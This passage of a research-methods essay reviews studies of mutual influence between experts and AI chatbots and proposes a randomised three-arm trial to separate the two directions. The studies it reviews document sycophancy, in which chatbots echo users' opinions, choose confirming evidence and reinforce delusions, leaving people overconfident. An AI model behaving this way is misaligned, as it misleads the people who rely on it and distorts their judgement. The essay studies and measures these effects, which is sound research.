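Suppose a transcript ends with the expert and the model both at 0.60. They may have started at 0.8 and 0.2, in which case the model moved twice as far as the expert and, under this mathematical model, *b* is twice *a*. They may have started at 0.9 and 0.3 and met halfway. Or both may have started at 0.60, and neither influenced the other. We need both starting views to tell these histories apart, but an ordinary transcript rarely includes the model's.

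In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) recorded the starting views of both the participants and the chatbot. The 266 online participants each considered one of 50 controversial topics. Some read a fixed statement, while others debated a chatbot that took a position, and in one group the chatbot also had personal information about the participant. The participants' opinions barely changed, but the chatbot's position moved substantially toward theirs. Both moved more when the chatbot had the personal information.

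In the averaging model, this corresponds to an *a* near zero and a larger *b*, so the pair would converge near the person's original view. In diagnosis, *a* may be larger, because people often hold political and moral opinions as part of their identity, while most physicians have less at stake in a first diagnosis. Chanda and colleagues' physicians, for example, adopted most of the correct answers they were shown.

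### Inferring direction from a transcript

Sometimes researchers have only transcripts to study because an experiment would be unethical. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) collected 390,447 messages from the conversations of 19 people who had developed delusions while using chatbots. They used a language model to label each message that endorsed a delusion, then estimated how much such a message raised the odds of further delusional messages from the same speaker and from the other speaker.

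| Path of influence | Initial strength (log-odds) | Half-life (turns) | Share left after three turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1% |
| Chatbot to person | 1.25 | 0.81 | 8% |
| Person to their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 42% |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 44% |

People had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while its effect on them was weaker but lasted longer. Over whole conversations, the chatbot's earlier messages had the largest average influence, and it was on the chatbot's own later messages. An assistant could show a similar pattern in a consultation. If a physician's opinion leads it to rank heart failure first, that ranking becomes part of the text it uses to compute its next reply, so the opinion may keep affecting its answers after the physician stops mentioning it.

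The method relies on timing. If the chatbot's messages help predict what the person writes next, beyond what the person's own earlier messages predict, the chatbot may have influenced the person. Mehta and colleagues caution that this shows statistical dependence and doesn't prove a cause. For example, if a blood test suggests a clot and the assistant mentions it one message before the physician does, an analysis of timing could attribute to the assistant a change that the test caused. Most participants were also recruited through a support community for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so the effect sizes are weak evidence about experts.

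### Becoming surer without learning anything

An average always lies between the views that go into it, so the averaging model cannot describe a conversation that leaves both sides more confident than either was at the start. New evidence can justify such a rise in confidence, as when a scan confirms the diagnosis. The model also keeps *a* and *b* constant, although a physician who has become more confident will probably move less on the next turn. Some of the language models that Lopez and colleagues tested gave in to nearly every argument and others to very few, so *b* also differs between models.

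Confidence can also grow without new evidence. Suppose a physician thinks heart failure and a clot are equally likely, and asks the assistant three times what else would fit heart failure. Each reply contains a true point that seems twice as likely if the patient has heart failure as if the patient has a clot. If the physician treats the three points as independent evidence, their confidence in heart failure will rise from 50% to 67%, then 80%, then 89%. But the assistant was looking for points that fit heart failure because the physician asked for them, and it would have found some whatever the patient had.

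Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, showed mathematically that this can mislead someone who applies Bayes' rule perfectly. The person only has to believe that the examples come from the world at large when the AI has chosen them to fit the person's hypothesis. Across many such people, each hypothesis stays as popular on average as before the conversations, but each person becomes more certain of their own.

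They tested the idea on 557 lay participants, who tried to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct, and received another sequence from GPT-5.1. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might see 8-10-12 if the AI was told to confirm the guess, or 2-8-14 if it was told to contradict it.

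| How the AI chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

GPT-5.1 without special instructions had much the same effect as a version told to confirm people's guesses. Participants did best with sequences chosen without regard to their guess, which were the closest equivalent to a blind answer in this experiment. They did less well with an AI meant to contradict them. This is a reason to be careful about replacing a blind second opinion with an assistant told to play devil's advocate, although results from a number puzzle are weak evidence about medicine.

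The task also favours the predicted result, because people's first guesses tend to be narrower than the true rule, so an example that confirms the guess also fits the rule. A physician can examine the patient or order a test that distinguishes between the two diagnoses. But experts also make the error at the centre of the theory. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading when it was not.

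### Conviction, trust and agreeable models

The largest experiments on agreeable models concern personal disputes and politics. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 lay participants in the United States. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past for eight turns with a model that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it.

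Afterward, people who had talked to the agreeable model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the model's answers higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. If professionals react the same way, an assistant that repeats their opinions could earn more of their trust than one that corrects them, and might then have more influence on later cases.

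These figures compare agreement with disapproval, because the experiments had no neutral condition. Part of the difference may have come from the critical model making people doubt themselves. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* helps to separate the effects of agreement and disagreement. In three experiments with 3,285 people, brief political conversations with agreeable chatbots increased certainty, and conversations with disagreeable ones reduced it. A one-sided choice of facts drove the change in certainty, while validation drove people's enjoyment. That fits Batista and Griffiths' account and suggests that removing compliments from an assistant's replies would not be enough to prevent overconfidence.

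More turns do not necessarily mean more influence. In Cheng and colleagues' other two experiments, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply. Agreement shifted their sense of being right by 2.0 and 1.5 points, more than eight turns did for people discussing their own lives. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because people know more about their own conflicts and may have firmer opinions about them. The researchers also didn't measure conviction after each turn. Everyday conversations may also be too short for much influence to build up. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants averaged 3.4 exchanges per discussion whether the AI was agreeable or objective, though they rated the objective version lower for respect.

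Asking people how much they trust a source is a poor way to measure its influence. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its agreement affected their judgement just as much.

No trial seems to have tested whether an agreeable model makes professionals more confident in their own field. Nearly all the physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial reported that the AI had increased their confidence, but the researchers did not vary how agreeable it was. Professionals know more than lay participants and can often check a claim. But they also have more reason to be confident in their first answer, and an assistant's agreement may remove the little doubt they had.

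### Bias that carries over to the next case

Influence can also build up from one case to the next. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) studied this in 1,401 lay participants. In the first experiment, 50 people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image-reading algorithm trained on these answers classified 65% of arrays as sad.

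The algorithm exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. If labels are random except that 53% of them say "sad", the most accurate prediction is "sad" every time. When the researchers trained the algorithm on labels like that, it always predicted "sad". When they trained it on accurate labels with the same slight tilt, the bias stayed at 3 points.

A new group of 50 people then judged 300 arrays. They gave an answer, saw the algorithm's answer and could change their own. Their initial answers, given before they saw the algorithm's, were "sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block of trials and 61.4% in the last. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such drift. Part of the difference came from the AI label, because participants who believed the AI was another person picked up less of its bias.

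This is a problem for anyone who records an expert's first answer as a baseline. Locking the answer before the advice appears stops the advice on that case from affecting it, but doesn't remove the influence of what the expert has absorbed from the assistant on earlier cases. By the twentieth case, E0 may already reflect some of the assistant's habits.

Some of what people absorb is useful. In a second experiment, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading to the right. After working with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points pushed their estimates up by about 2 points, and by about 5 in a follow-up that used only that algorithm. The accurate and biased algorithms influenced people equally when measured against their starting performance, but people thought the accurate one had influenced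 them more.

Participants in the face experiment changed their answer in 33% of trials when the AI disagreed and in 0.3% when it agreed. In a separate experiment without a partner, people changed about 4% of their answers. The AI's agreement seems to have prevented most of the changes participants would have made on their own, including any that would have corrected a mistake.

In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, influence passed from one group of people to the algorithm and then to another group. They call this a feedback loop, but the algorithm never responded to the people who used it. An assistant that also adapts to its user could reinforce that user's particular bias, but this experiment could not test that possibility.

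### Live suggestions during a consultation

The closest test with professionals is a randomised simulation by Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, based on 40 deliberately difficult cases. An assistant listened to each conversation and kept updating a list of possible diagnoses and questions the physician might ask. The physicians saw its suggestions in 140 consultations. In the other 120, the assistant ran in the background and the physicians had no diagnostic aids.

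Physicians included the correct diagnosis in their final three in 75% of consultations with visible suggestions and 65% of those without, an adjusted difference of 12.3 percentage points (confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The benefit might be smaller in ordinary practice, where physicians can look things up.

The hidden suggestions provide a baseline for over-reliance because they show how often physicians make the same mistakes as the assistant without seeing its suggestions. The second and third rows below are calculated from the published counts, assuming the assistant's leading suggestion was correct whenever the researchers did not classify it as wrong.

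| Physician's first diagnosis | Suggestions visible | Suggestions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the assistant's wrong suggestion | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| Was correct although the suggestion was wrong | 6 of 51 (12%) | 14 of 47 (30%) |
| Matched the assistant's correct suggestion | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |

The adjusted difference in the first row was 17 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so the data suggest over-reliance but do not establish it. With visible suggestions, the share of correct first diagnoses was about 18 points higher when the assistant was right and about 18 points lower when it was wrong. If those estimates are accurate, the assistant improves first diagnoses overall only if it is right more than half the time, as it was here.

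The 40% match with hidden suggestions has at least two possible explanations. Physicians and AI may make the same mistakes on difficult cases. The physician may also have steered the assistant, which had only the information that came up in the conversation. A physician who suspects heart failure will ask about swollen ankles and trouble lying flat, and may never ask about a recent operation. Hiding the suggestions from the physician therefore doesn't make them independent of the physician's thinking.

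When the physician can see the assistant's suggestions, the list can change the physician's next question, and the patient's reply can then change the list, until the consultation ends. This feedback can also change which consultations end with a wrong suggestion, so the two groups in the table's first row are not strictly comparable. The assistant was wrong about equally often in both groups, in 36% of consultations with visible suggestions and 39% without, which makes a large distortion less likely.

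In an exploratory analysis, the assistant helped most on the hardest cases, and physicians did 7.7 points worse with it on the easiest quarter of cases. But the researchers classified cases by how well unassisted physicians had done on them. If those physicians did well on a case by chance, the case would look easy and the assistant would look harmful. Chance low scores would likewise make a case look hard and the assistant look helpful.

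The assistant ran on GPT-4o and a smaller version of that model in spring 2025, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes it. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, but it would still depend on the physician's questions. The researchers collected diagnoses only at the end of each consultation, so when the physician and the assistant finished with the same wrong answer, the data cannot show which of them had it first.

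## Designing a study that separates the two directions

A trial can show who had a wrong answer first if it records what the expert and the model each conclude alone, then controls which answer the expert sees. This design uses three randomised groups, or arms. Its unit is the *case*, which is one expert working through one vignette. If 100 physicians each complete 20 vignettes, the trial has 2,000 cases.

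### Building the trial

1. The researchers choose unpublished vignettes with confirmed diagnoses. They run a pilot to check that the experts and the model each get some of them wrong.
2. The expert reads a vignette and records a diagnosis, the alternatives, the next steps and a confidence rating. The software locks this first answer (E0). Nobody knows yet which arm the case will enter.
3. The software sends the model two requests in separate, fresh conversations. One contains only the vignette and produces the blind answer (M0). The other adds the expert's first answer and produces the exposed answer (M1). The software saves both for every case, including those where the expert will see neither.
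4. A computer randomly assigns the case to a second look without AI, a blind answer or an exposed answer.
5. The expert records a final answer (E1) with a new confidence rating, and moves on without learning whether it was right.
6. After the trial, clinicians who don't know the arms score all the answers.

Recording advice without showing it to anyone is an established technique, which Wang and Baiocchi (2026) call silent deployment in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*.

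The two AI arms should differ only in whether the model read the expert's opinion. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, the format of a model's advice had a large effect on radiologists' accuracy, so both arms need the same model, instructions and number of diagnoses. An exposed model may open its answer by telling the physician they are right, which a blind model can't do. Removing such remarks isolates the effect of content steering, while keeping them is closer to everyday use. The software should wait until it has both answers before showing either, because a longer pause in one arm could reveal the assignment.

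### What each comparison measures

| Comparison | Cases it uses | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| M1 against M0 | All cases in all arms | Expert-to-model effect |
| E1 after a blind answer against E1 after a second look | Two arms | Model-to-expert effect |
| E1 after an exposed answer against E1 after a blind one | Two arms | Loop effect |
| E1 after an exposed answer against E1 after a second look | Two arms | Total effect of consulting an assistant that has read the expert's opinion |

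The total effect is the sum of the model-to-expert effect and the loop effect. The software saves both model answers for each case, so the expert-to-model effect can be measured without relying on the randomisation. The other comparisons need randomisation because an expert who has given a final answer to a case under one condition can't answer it afresh under another.

### Why the first answer comes before randomisation

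The analysis has to treat initially wrong and initially right cases separately. This split is valid because the expert answered before the computer randomly assigned the case to an arm, so the assignment cannot have affected whether that answer was right. Within each group, chance alone decides which arm a case enters. Splitting a trial's results by something participants did during the trial is often a mistake, because the treatment may have influenced it.

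If people are assigned to groups before they give their first answers, the groups may differ in accuracy before anyone sees the AI's suggestions. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 97 participants, mostly nephrologists, were randomised to diagnose complex vignettes with or without GPT-5. Those in the AI group gave a first answer, saw a fixed suggestion from the model and answered again. The correct diagnosis was among their top three in 25.4% of first answers and 57.5% of final ones, compared with 37.2% of answers in the group without AI. The AI group was therefore about 12 percentage points behind before it saw any suggestions.

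The article doesn't explain the gap. It may be partly chance, and participants decided how many vignettes to complete, so the groups may have differed in their mix of people and cases. Participants who knew that help was coming may also have put less effort into their first answers. In that case, the before-and-after gain of 32 points overstates what the AI added, and the 20-point difference between the groups is the better estimate. The cases the AI group first got wrong would also include some they would normally have got right, so those cases would not be comparable with the ones the other group first got wrong.

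Because the software saves both model answers before the assignment, researchers can also identify cases where only the blind answer or only the exposed answer was right. They should not split the results by whether the answer the expert saw was right, because exposure changes which cases end up in each group.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Each arm has 2,000 cases, and the expert's first answer is right in 1,400 of them. The expert adopts the model's answer in half of the cases where only the model is right, and gives up the right answer in a fifth of the cases where only the expert is right. Experts who take a second look without AI keep their first answers.

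The blind model is right in 80% of cases, both when the expert was right and when the expert was wrong. The exposed model is right in 95% of cases when the expert was right, but only 55% when the expert was wrong.

| | Second look | Blind answer | Exposed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right, of 600 cases the expert had wrong | | 480 | 330 |
| Rescues | 0 | 240 | 165 |
| Model wrong, of 1,400 cases the expert had right | | 280 | 70 |
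| Harmful switches | 0 | 56 | 14 |
| Final answers right | 1,400 | 1,584 | 1,551 |

The model-to-expert effect is 184 more right answers, or 9.2 percentage points. The loop effect is 33 fewer right answers, or −1.65 points, because 75 fewer rescues were only partly offset by 42 fewer harmful switches.

Reading the expert's opinion raises the model's accuracy from 80% (1,600 of 2,000 cases) to 83% (1,660). A developer who tested only the model would conclude that it should read the opinion, even though the experts then end up with fewer right answers. The gain comes from cases the expert had already solved, where a right answer from the model can only keep the expert from switching to a wrong one.

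The loop effect also depends on how often experts start out wrong. At these rates, exposure prevents 12.5 rescues per 100 initially wrong cases and 3 harmful switches per 100 initially right ones. The two effects balance when about 19% of first answers are wrong. If fewer are wrong, exposure would improve the experts' final accuracy, and a trial would lead to the opposite conclusion even though these rates hadn't changed.

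The assumed adoption rate is realistic. When the AI was right and their own answer was wrong, Bentegeac and colleagues' participants corrected 85 of 178 answers (48%), and Chanda and colleagues' physicians corrected 64%. The rate of giving up right answers is less certain. Chanda and colleagues' physicians did so in 35% of the cases where the assistant was wrong. Bentegeac and colleagues report only 1 harmful switch among 69 initially right answers, but those 69 appear to include cases where the AI was also right, so the rate after wrong advice must be higher than 1 in 69. With Chanda and colleagues' two rates in place of the invented ones, the loop would lose about 22 right answers instead of 33.

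### How many cases the trial needs

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. For two proportions p₁ and p₂, Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give a formula that then becomes

cases per arm = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

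For final accuracy in the two AI arms, this is 7.85 × (0.792 × 0.208 + 0.7755 × 0.2245) / 0.0165², or about 9,800. For the rescue rate, it is 7.85 × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.275 × 0.725) / 0.125², or about 221.

| Outcome | Blind | Exposed | Cases needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer right | 79.2% | 77.55% | About 9,800 |
| Rescue | 40% | 27.5% | About 221 initially wrong (737 in all) |
| Harmful switch | 4% | 1% | About 422 initially right (603 in all) |

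A difference in final accuracy takes so many more cases to detect because the lost rescues and the prevented harmful switches largely cancel out. A trial with 2,000 cases per arm would detect that difference only about a quarter of the time, but would almost certainly detect the difference in rescues.

Researchers should base the sample size on the smallest difference that would matter and treat published effects as upper bounds, as Naqvi and colleagues recommend. If exposure lowered the rescue rate by 6.25 percentage points instead of 12.5, the trial would need about 930 initially wrong cases per arm. Testing rescues and harmful switches as two main outcomes, each at the 2.5% significance level, raises the requirements in the table to about 268 initially wrong and 511 initially right cases.

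These figures assume that cases are independent, but answers from the same clinician resemble each other. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this similarity. If each clinician works in only one arm, the required number of cases grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of relevant cases per clinician. If each clinician sees 20 cases, 6 of them initially wrong, then m is 6, and an ICC of 0.1 gives a factor of 1.5. The trial then needs about 332 initially wrong cases per arm, or 56 clinicians in each of the three arms and 168 in total.

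If every clinician works in all three arms, differences in skill affect the arms equally. *Design effect in multicenter studies* (Vierron and Giraudeau, 2009) shows that grouping people by centre, or here by clinician, can raise or lower a trial's power, depending partly on how evenly the treatments are spread across centres. When randomisation takes place within each group, the factor that multiplies the sample size falls to 1 − ICC, according to *Update on the General Practice Optimising Structured Monitoring to Improve Clinical Outcomes*, the analysis plan for a diabetes trial. The plan does not apply that reduction because the ICC is hard to estimate. Even without it, having every clinician work in all three arms lowers the number needed in the example from 168 to 111. The saving is smaller if clinicians differ a lot in how they respond to exposed answers.

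Using too few vignettes creates the same problem. If a thousand physicians worked through six vignettes, the result would be precise for those six but a poor guide to others. Lopez and colleagues found that the effect of a clinician's input varied by case as well as by model.

### Randomising cases or clinicians

Assigning each case separately requires fewer clinicians, but earlier cases can affect later ones. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated exposure.

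They calculated the resulting error for yes-or-no decisions when people gradually come to agree more with an algorithm. In a long trial that randomises each decision, the estimated benefit of always having the algorithm is off by

−(1 − p) × (2μ − 1) × β,

where p is the share of decisions with advice, μ is the advice's accuracy and β is how much constant exposure raises agreement. With advice in two thirds of cases, 80% accuracy and a 10-point rise in agreement, the trial understates the benefit by 2 points. The reason is that participants who see advice only some of the time never become as reliant on it as those who always see it.

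This error affects the comparison between AI and no AI. The loop comparison has a subtler problem because both AI arms use the same clinicians, who base their trust in the assistant on a mixture of blind and exposed answers. Ordinary users who share their opinions see only exposed answers, which match those opinions more often and may lead them to trust the assistant too much. A case-level trial can therefore miss harm that builds up over months.

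Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning each person a schedule for the whole study: some always have assistance, some never do, and others start or stop at staggered times. Comparing newcomers with long-term users shows the effect of habituation. Comparing people who have just lost assistance with people who never had it shows whether assistance changed their unassisted skill. Researchers could adapt this design to study the loop by giving some clinicians only blind answers, giving others only exposed ones, and switching a third group from one to the other partway through.

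Wang and Baiocchi's design needs many participants. In their simulations of growing automation bias, it had a smaller overall error than randomising each decision only with more than about 830 participants when β was 0.1, or about 175 when β was 0.2. A trial with around 100 clinicians would probably do better to randomise cases and check whether the effects differ between early and late ones. Their method also assumes a fixed algorithm that gives a single recommendation. They leave for future work the case where a language model and its user adapt to each other.

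### Other designs

| Design | What it identifies | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Tell experts that the model did or did not see their view, and vary separately whether it did | Effect of the answer's content, and effect of believing it to be independent | Experts believe what the researchers tell them |
| Show the model another expert's view | Effect of the expert's own view, beyond that of any expert's view | The two experts' errors are largely separate |
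| Replay recorded inputs | Expert-to-model effect | Experts would have written the same thing to this model |
| Randomise single turns | Short-term effect of one message | Researchers can account for earlier turns |
| Use random variation between model answers | Effect on experts of one answer instead of another | Only chance determines who sees which answer |
| Fit cross-lagged or dyadic models to usage logs | Which side's answers predict the other's | Nothing unrecorded influences both sides |

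Experts should give an assistant's agreement less weight when they know it has read their opinion. The four-group design, which varies what experts are told, tests whether they do, a question the three-arm trial leaves open. If they do, a simple disclosure might prevent some of the false reassurance. But two of the four groups are told something false, so the study requires ethical approval and an explanation afterward. Researchers could avoid the deception by telling half the experts the truth and the other half only that the assistant may have read their answer.

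Researchers should also check whether experts can tell AI readings from human ones without being told the source. *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China* describes such a check, in which senior radiologists received a reading from either an AI or a junior colleague and guessed its source. They were right in 26.8% of cases, wrong in 24.9% and unsure in the rest, so the blinding worked.

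A model that sees an expert's answer before giving its own gains information, but its answer is no longer independent of the expert who will read it. Showing the model a different expert's answer separates these two effects. In the worked example, suppose the model sees the initial answer of a second expert, who is also right 70% of the time and makes errors independently of the first. The model would be right in 83% of all cases, including 83% of those the first expert had wrong. After reading the model's answers, the first expert would have about 1,601 right answers, compared with 1,584 if the model had seen no expert's answer and 1,551 if it had seen the first expert's own. The extra information adds 17 right answers, and the loss of independence removes 50. Real experts tend to miss the same difficult cases, so both figures would probably be smaller in practice.

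Replaying recorded inputs, as Lopez and colleagues did, is easy and precise, but it cannot show what an expert would do next. It also works poorly beyond the first turn, because the expert's later messages responded to replies that the new run may not contain. A useful control is to replace the expert's words with irrelevant text. If that text changes the model's diagnosis as much as a clinician's opinion does, the model is not responding to the opinion's content. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) used this method on models that predicted people's choices from earlier chats. The models appeared to rely mainly on the structure of the dialogue, not on details of what the people had written.

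Randomising single turns lets researchers run the experiment in a live conversation. Before each reply, the software decides at random whether to show the model the expert's latest opinion. But earlier text stays in the conversation, so hiding an opinion on the fifth turn achieves little if the model repeated it on the fourth.

Researchers can use a model's random variation instead of planting errors. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the assistant gave different physicians different assessments of the same vignette and told at least one that a patient with a temperature of 99.6 °F had a fever. Researchers can control this variation by saving several of the model's real answers and drawing one at random for each participant. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) did this with three recorded answers to each question.

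This method works well for blind answers because every expert's request is identical. An exposed answer depends on what the expert wrote, so researchers can compare only answers to the same message. The method also provides no information about errors that the model makes every time. Two sampled answers may differ in tone and reasoning as well as in the diagnosis. To attribute the effect to the diagnosis, researchers must assume that the influence passes only through the diagnosis, which *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) calls an exclusion restriction.

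Usage logs provide the most data but the weakest support for causal claims. A cross-lagged model predicts each side's next answer from both sides' previous answers. A dyadic model treats the expert and the assistant as a pair and estimates how each one's starting view relates to both outcomes. In either model, the effect of a shared cause, such as a new test result, can look like influence between the two, so these methods are better for finding patterns worth testing than for establishing the direction of influence.

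### Faults and how they show

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Carry-over in the expert | First answers drift toward the model's habits, or effects differ between early and late cases |
| Carry-over in the model | A blind answer contains details from an earlier case or from the expert's message |
| Changed model version | Blind answers to the same vignettes shift on a particular date |
| Unrealistic error rates | The model or the experts are right much more or less often than in ordinary work |
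| Faulty automated scoring | The same diagnosis gets different scores, or "switches" appear where the expert changed nothing |
| Uneven dropout | More final answers are missing in one arm |
| Broken procedure | Some requests in the exposed arm lack the expert's view |

In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians pasted text into the assistant themselves. Some left out their own answers, and some did not start a new conversation for each case, so the model could still read the previous patient's details. Researchers can prevent both errors by using software to send the requests. Everett and colleagues also mention model updates as one possible reason their AI scored differently than in the earlier trial with the same vignettes. Researchers can fix the model version where the provider allows it and rerun a few test vignettes every day to detect changes.

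Error rates can change the sign of a result, as the 19% threshold in the worked example shows. Cusacovich and colleagues chose difficult cases as a stress test. This is a reasonable way to look for over-reliance, but it would exaggerate the harm from exposure in routine work. How often an algorithm raises an alarm matters too. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), simulated judges responded differently once an algorithm made too many positive predictions, so the algorithm's measured effect depended on the threshold the researchers set. Reporting rescues and harmful switches separately lets readers adjust for the error rates in their own setting.

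Automated scoring is especially risky for rare outcomes. Suppose a scoring model makes random mistakes on 5% of final answers. In the blind arm of the example, it would count about 67 answers that were right from start to finish as harmful switches, more than the 56 real ones. Clinicians should therefore score every answer that changed, and the software should give an unchanged answer the same score both times. A scoring model might also give higher scores to answers phrased like a language model's, which would make the AI arms look better than they are. Clinicians could detect this by rescoring a random sample from each arm.

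Dropout can depend on the treatment. In Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, 16.1% of participants who saw random sequences gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the AI confirmed. If people left because the sequences kept contradicting them, the measured fall in confidence may be too small. A clinical trial could have the same problem, because the blind arm will produce more disagreement. Researchers can check how much the missing final answers matter by counting them all first as right and then as wrong.

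### Judging the pair as a whole

Some researchers would question the purpose of separating the two directions. Rodman and Zwaan (2026), in the editorial *We need a new paradigm to think about generative AI*, argue that researchers should study the clinician and the model together. In their view, showing that a model commits a particular fallacy reveals little about whether it helps a clinician care for patients. Clinicians already benefit from second opinions from colleagues who are sometimes wrong. A model's flaws might even be useful. For example, if the model relies on how common a disease is in the population while the clinician adjusts for local conditions, a visible mismatch between them could prompt the clinician to think again. They also point out that vignettes written to provoke an error show that it can happen, but not how often it does.

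The worked example supports part of this argument. The exposed model is more accurate, yet the experts who use it do worse, so testing the model alone wouldn't show which arrangement is better. The three-arm trial fits Rodman and Zwaan's position in that its main outcomes are the expert's final answers.

But a designer needs to know more than the pair's overall performance. Suppose a hospital compared physicians who consult an assistant in the usual way with physicians who have no AI. In the example, it would find 151 more right answers per 2,000 cases and might reasonably buy the system. It would not discover that withholding the physician's opinion from the model's first answer would add another 33. Rodman and Zwaan hope that a mismatch between the clinician and the model will prompt reflection. Showing the model the clinician's opinion tends to remove that mismatch, so by their own reasoning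 it matters whether the model has seen it.

Their argument is stronger when resources are limited. The loop effect in the example is less than a fifth of the benefit of a blind answer, and detecting it in final accuracy would take nearly 30,000 cases across three arms. A hospital that can afford only one comparison should test whether its clinicians do better with the system than without it. A developer has more reason to study the loop, because a separate request to the model costs little and can change the advice every user receives.

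### What researchers have run so far

A limited search of PubMed and preprints up to December 2026 found no trial that had run the full design, though the closest studies each include parts of it. The search did not cover registries, which may list trials still in progress.

| Study | First answer recorded | Group without AI | Blind answer shown | Exposed answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues | Expert-first group only | No | AI-first group only | Yes |
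| Bentegeac and colleagues | AI group | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chanda and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Batista and Griffiths | Yes | No | Nearest equivalent | Yes |

Batista and Griffiths came closest to measuring the loop, although they studied lay people solving a number puzzle. Their independent sequences came from a prepared list, not from the chatbot choosing without seeing the user's guess, so comparing them with the ordinary chatbot's sequences changed both the source of the evidence and its independence. Experiments that make a model more or less agreeable, such as *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, do not isolate the effect of independence either, because even a model told to be objective has still read the user's opinion.

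The full design need not be unusually large. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnose 40 vignettes alone, then again the same day after reading a model's suggestions. Average accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among intermediate physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. No physicians reviewed the vignettes a second time without AI for comparison, so Li and colleagues could not rule out that remembering the cases contributed to the gain.

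Judging by their first-round scores, the physicians gave about 870 wrong first answers. If the researchers had randomised each case to one of the three arms after the first answer, each arm would have had about 290 initially wrong cases, more than the 221 required in the worked example before allowing for clustering. The extra work would mainly have been generating an exposed answer for each of the 1,680 cases. Forty vignettes is a small sample of diseases, so spreading the same number of cases over more vignettes would make a trial's results generalise better.
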